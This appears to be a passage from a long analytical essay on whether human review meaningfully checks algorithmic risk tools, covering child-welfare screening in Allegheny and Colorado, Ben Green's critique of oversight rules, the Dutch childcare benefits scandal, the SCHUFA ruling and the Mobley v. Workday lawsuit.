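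The county introduced the tool for everyone at once, so the study has no neglect referrals from the same period that screeners handled without the tool. It compares the racial gap before and after August 2016 and attributes the change to the tool. Another change that year, such as staff training about racial bias, might have produced the same numbers, but the researchers know of none. They also controlled for the type of allegation and who reported it, partly because the opioid crisis had mainly affected white communities. But their yearly estimates show that the overall screening gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded, and that the reduction lasted only among referrals with the highest scores.

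For removals, they had a better comparison in abuse referrals, which the county always investigates, regardless of the score. The 1.7-point reduction comes from this comparison, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%, so the finding on removals is less firm than the one on screening.

The county advertises larger effects than the published paper supports. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83% and the gap in removals by 73%. The published paper's figures are 65% and 48%.

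### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in a large Colorado county that avoided the before-and-after problem. Vaithianathan's research center also built this county's tool, and she and Putnam-Hornstein led the research program that included the trial. But Grimon and Mills, the economists who ran the trial, were not among the tool's developers.

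In this county, teams of about six social workers discuss and decide each referral together. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in all, to one of two groups. Teams could look up the score for one group but not for the other. There was no default, and nobody had to use the score, although teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state. This is an advantage over the Allegheny studies, which mostly evaluate child welfare decisions using later child welfare decisions.

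Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, according to the paper's main results, although its abstract gives 29%. The 21% estimate has a p-value of 0.068, so a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit also improved, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds in advance but not the method of combining them. All six improved, which makes a real benefit likely, but its size is uncertain.

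The teams investigated about as many children as before, and no more of those with high scores, so they did not get these results by following the scores. Even so, investigators found injuries more often in the families they visited, and the children whom teams screened out had fewer harm-related hospital visits later. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since they mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often when the score was available.

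The evidence on disparities is much weaker. The estimates suggest that the tool narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Racial gaps in investigations shrank sharply among children with low scores, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

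Grimon and Mills also asked whether the tool would do better without people. They couldn't test this directly because the legal grounds for an investigation don't always match a high score. Instead, they estimated what would happen if the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favored the tool. Teams with the tool still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the tool alone would also have led the county to investigate significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without it did.

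A default like Allegheny's would probably have added little in Colorado. Children whom teams screened out with a score of 20 went on to suffer far more harm than average when the teams couldn't see the scores, but did only slightly worse than average when they could. Teams that saw the scores were already finding most of the children whom a default would have caught. In Allegheny, however, most of the reduction in disparities came from referrals where the default applied. The two places differ in many ways, including the use of teams, so these results don't show which design is better.

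The benefits may also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions made with and without a similar tool's score in another large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, staff there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals when they had the score, but this effect weakened over time, and the score made no difference to higher-risk referrals.

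### When the score was wrong

The developers' defense depends on people noticing the tool's mistakes, and a technical fault in Allegheny gave researchers a way to check whether they do. For more than two years, the tool sometimes showed screeners the wrong score, in part because database queries returned zeros in place of real information. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

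When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also resisted false alarms to some extent, though they still investigated 57% of the referrals that the tool had wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all referrals with that label. The screeners didn't show complete automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They did much better than the staff in Toronto, whose posted flags never differed from the model's predictions.

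This kind of mistake was also relatively easy to catch, because screeners could still look up the correct information in the county's records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might rely on the tool more. A score also counted as wrong here only if it differed from what the model should have produced. A screener who corrects for a missing jail record won't necessarily notice that the model overrates the risk in poor families.

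Screeners also differ in their judgment. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to investigate, even at the same score.

### What is left of the charge

The "bait and switch" label doesn't fit Allegheny well. Kapoor and Narayanan quote no promise by the county or the developers to automate decisions or cut staff, and the developers had ruled out full automation in print four years before the Associated Press story. The developers' defense that a human decides resembles Epic's reply about clinical workflows, but in Allegheny there is direct evidence that the humans often disagreed with the tool and sometimes corrected it.

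That defense doesn't help a family that wants to challenge its score. Families in Allegheny can't see their scores, and the county resisted when a judge demanded one. Dalton told the Associated Press that disclosure might discourage parents from seeking services. Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, said it would give families their scores on request, so counties can choose whether to disclose them.

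The county also describes the score misleadingly. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model actually predicts whether a court will remove the child from home, which is an official response to suspected harm. Some children suffer harm that no official sees, and courts sometimes remove children by mistake. This is the second flaw on Wang and her co-authors' list, predicting what is measurable instead of what matters, and a screener cannot fix it by using the score carefully.

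Kapoor and Narayanan mainly demanded proof before anyone relies on a tool. Allegheny did more than most buyers. It commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, and had the model validated before launch, but that validation had the leakage. The Colorado trial began more than four years after Allegheny's tool went live, and it tested a version without the default.

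## Whether human review is a real check and who is liable when it fails

Call screeners in Allegheny County overrode the tool about a third of the time and caught some of its mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that reviewers elsewhere will do as well. Their post in AI as Normal Technology cites Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who argues that human oversight mostly makes bad tools look acceptable.

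### Green's survey of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for particular tools. He found three approaches.

| What the documents call for | Number | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No important decision made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A rubber stamp is enough to comply |
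| A person with discretion to depart from the tool | 14 | People tend to depart from it at the wrong times |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and the suggested ingredients rarely help |

Those ingredients are the authority to override the tool, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. In some of the experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Police in London, who were free to ignore a facial recognition system, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

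Green's first finding is therefore that people can't provide the oversight these rules require. His second is that the rules make faulty tools seem legitimate. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the scores are useless if they never change sentences, and that if they do, the court should have examined their accuracy more closely.

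Green also describes a public agency doing something very close to the bait and switch. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. He thinks this lets governments and vendors "have it both ways".

Green is pessimistic about human review partly because agencies adopt a tool that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is strong when the reviewer and the tool have the same information, but Allegheny's screeners hear the allegation, which the model doesn't use. Green also expects people to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes, whereas the teams in the Colorado trial seem to have paid more attention to the current allegation when they had a score. He mentions Allegheny's corrected errors only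 briefly, as an exception, but they suggest that review can work when reviewers have information the tool lacks and time to use it.

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works. It would then have to publish the justification for public review and approval before using the tool. If officials didn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they would have to improve it or drop it.

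In Toronto, this would have meant showing in advance that staff could recognize a wrong forecast, which is hard when laboratory results arrive a day late. The proposal would prevent many careless purchases, but it would be difficult to apply to a new tool because the best evidence on human review, such as the Colorado trial, comes from agencies that were already using a tool.

### Rare overrides and bad overrides

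Few agencies have published how often their staff override a tool, and the known rates vary widely. In Toronto, the posted flags always matched the model. In Poland, employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than 1 in 100 results, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors. Staff in Allegheny override their tool far more often.

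A low override rate suggests that the human reviewer adds little, unless the tool is nearly always right. Some European regulators therefore treat constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a high override rate doesn't show that the review works. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all leaves 100 errors, while one who overrides 100 at random corrects about 10 errors and introduces about 90, for a total of about 180. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

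In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

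Other studies Green cites found that American judges often override a recommendation to release someone, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may have reasons besides risk for jailing someone, so an override that looks wrong based on risk alone isn't always a mistake, but it doesn't protect against the tool's errors either.

To rely on the "human decides" defense, an agency would therefore have to show that its reviewers override the tool mainly when it is wrong, not just that they sometimes override it. Allegheny has some evidence of this from the period when a fault showed screeners incorrect scores. Reviewers in Toronto and the Polish employment offices overrode their tools too rarely to show this, and most of the bail judges overrode theirs in the wrong cases.

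### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Kapoor and Narayanan's post presents the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case with no human check. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most were from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

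Amnesty's report says that civil servants reviewed the high-risk applications by hand, but received no information about why the model had scored an application as high risk. An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" can't tell whether the model has made a mistake, and may start looking for fraud. The post is therefore wrong to say that after the authority introduced the algorithm, "no human was in the loop to override the algorithm's flawed decisions." Amnesty's account supports Green better than the post's version does, because human review existed and still failed.

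The post also blames the algorithm for too much. The model picked applications for officials to check, and the officials made the accusations. Fraud teams also pursued parents for having used a particular childcare agency. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that officials applied the law so strictly that a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could have to repay a whole year's benefit. A more accurate model would not have fixed either practice.

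Amnesty's researchers found that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The post wrongly describes this input as dual nationality. Using citizenship is still discriminatory, and Amnesty called it racial profiling.

The post also says the tax authority paid a €3.7 million fine for lapses during "the model's creation", but the fine was for a different system, a fraud blacklist called FSV. The Dutch data protection authority's decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), covers the use of that list from November 2013 to February 2020. The penalties included €1 million for keeping the list without a legal basis and €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website. The post is right that this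 was the largest such fine in the country, at least at the time, as Global Data Review's *Dutch tax authority slapped with second record GDPR fine* (2022) confirms.

An earlier fine fits the post's description better. In December 2021 the same regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it handled nationality data in childcare benefits, including its use of nationality in the risk model.

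The tax authority ran this system itself, and the post identifies no vendor, sales promise or fine print. The case is good evidence that an institution can do great harm by trusting a risk score, but it is not an example of a bait and switch.

### Who takes the blame

The post also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human can absorb the blame to protect the technology and the institution behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

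Green applies the idea to government algorithms. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief told *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concedes that the investigators could have been more thorough, which makes them less helpless than Elish's nuclear operators. He objects that the people who chose the system escaped responsibility for that choice.

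It's less clear how often human reviewers take the blame when risk prediction tools fail. Toronto officials cited staff review to defend the pilot, but they didn't publicly blame the staff. In the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned, and the parents, who had no part in running the system, suffered the most. Elish's idea is a useful warning that a human in the loop can be there to absorb blame, but someone has to check in each case who actually took it.

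### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A reader of the post predicted that a court would eventually have to decide whether the software or its human monitor was at fault. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the related question of whether a company that only supplies a score can be the one making the decision.

The case (C-634/21) began when a bank refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only informed its business partners, who made the decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan had criticized both defenses in their post a year before the judgment.

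The legal dispute was over Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's position implied that the article didn't apply to it, since a bank made the final decision.

In December 2023 the court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would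 not have to provide it.

Under this ruling, a vendor can't escape Article 22 with fine print telling customers to make the final decision if those customers nearly always follow the score. But the court didn't say how strongly customers must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. It probably covers a tool if the lender using it rejects 95% of low scorers, but it might not cover one that staff override a third of the time. The ruling also concerns people's rights over automated decisions about them, so it doesn't help Toronto's swimmers. Separately, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed for effective human oversight, a duty now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

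### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case is about hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. No one has proven that Workday's software discriminates, and the rulings so far concern whether and how the case can proceed.

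Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in a 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Federal law's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. The judge found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its software, which rejected some candidates and recommended others. If so, Workday could be liable as their agent.

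Lin compared this with an employer who sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet doesn't take part in deciding whom to hire. She also imagined a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. Like the European judges in the SCHUFA case, she was trying to close a gap that opens when one company in effect makes a decision that its customer formally issues.

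Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday didn't find candidates for employers. Lin also found that he had not alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. His main remaining theory was disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim as a "collective". The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The AI must also have passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. This early step had a low standard of proof, and Workday could challenge it after the two sides exchanged evidence.

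The same order contains the best example of the bait and switch in any of these cases. Workday said on its website that the software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In court, Workday said that it "does not recommend, screen out" or otherwise assess applicants' chances of success. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the website and with Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job from "low" to "strong". Workday answered that employers choose whether to turn such features on, and that its AI can't reject anyone without the employer's participation. Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without making the final rejection.

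Workday then kept trying to narrow the case. In early 2026 Lin rejected its argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. On June 22 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claims she allowed included some under California law and one that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment. On procedural grounds, she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants. Workday told reporters that its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

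Workday has done better in disputes over evidence. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes two setbacks for the applicants. The court found that Workday doesn't control or possess its customers' applicant data, even though the data is on its servers. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because the company's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. The applicants can therefore sue Workday but can't get from it much of the information that would show whether its tools discriminate.

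Workday used this on 10 November 2026, when it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject a broader class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of those who joined. It also pointed out that the applicants' expert hadn't analyzed age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

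It also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection through Workday's platform indeed doesn't mean its AI was responsible. But this doesn't show that the AI treats older and younger applicants equally, which would require comparing the two groups' results at employers that had enabled the feature.

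Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to judge its role job by job. Workday is therefore using human review as a defense against group lawsuits as well as against blame. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, which would be impractical for most rejected applicants.
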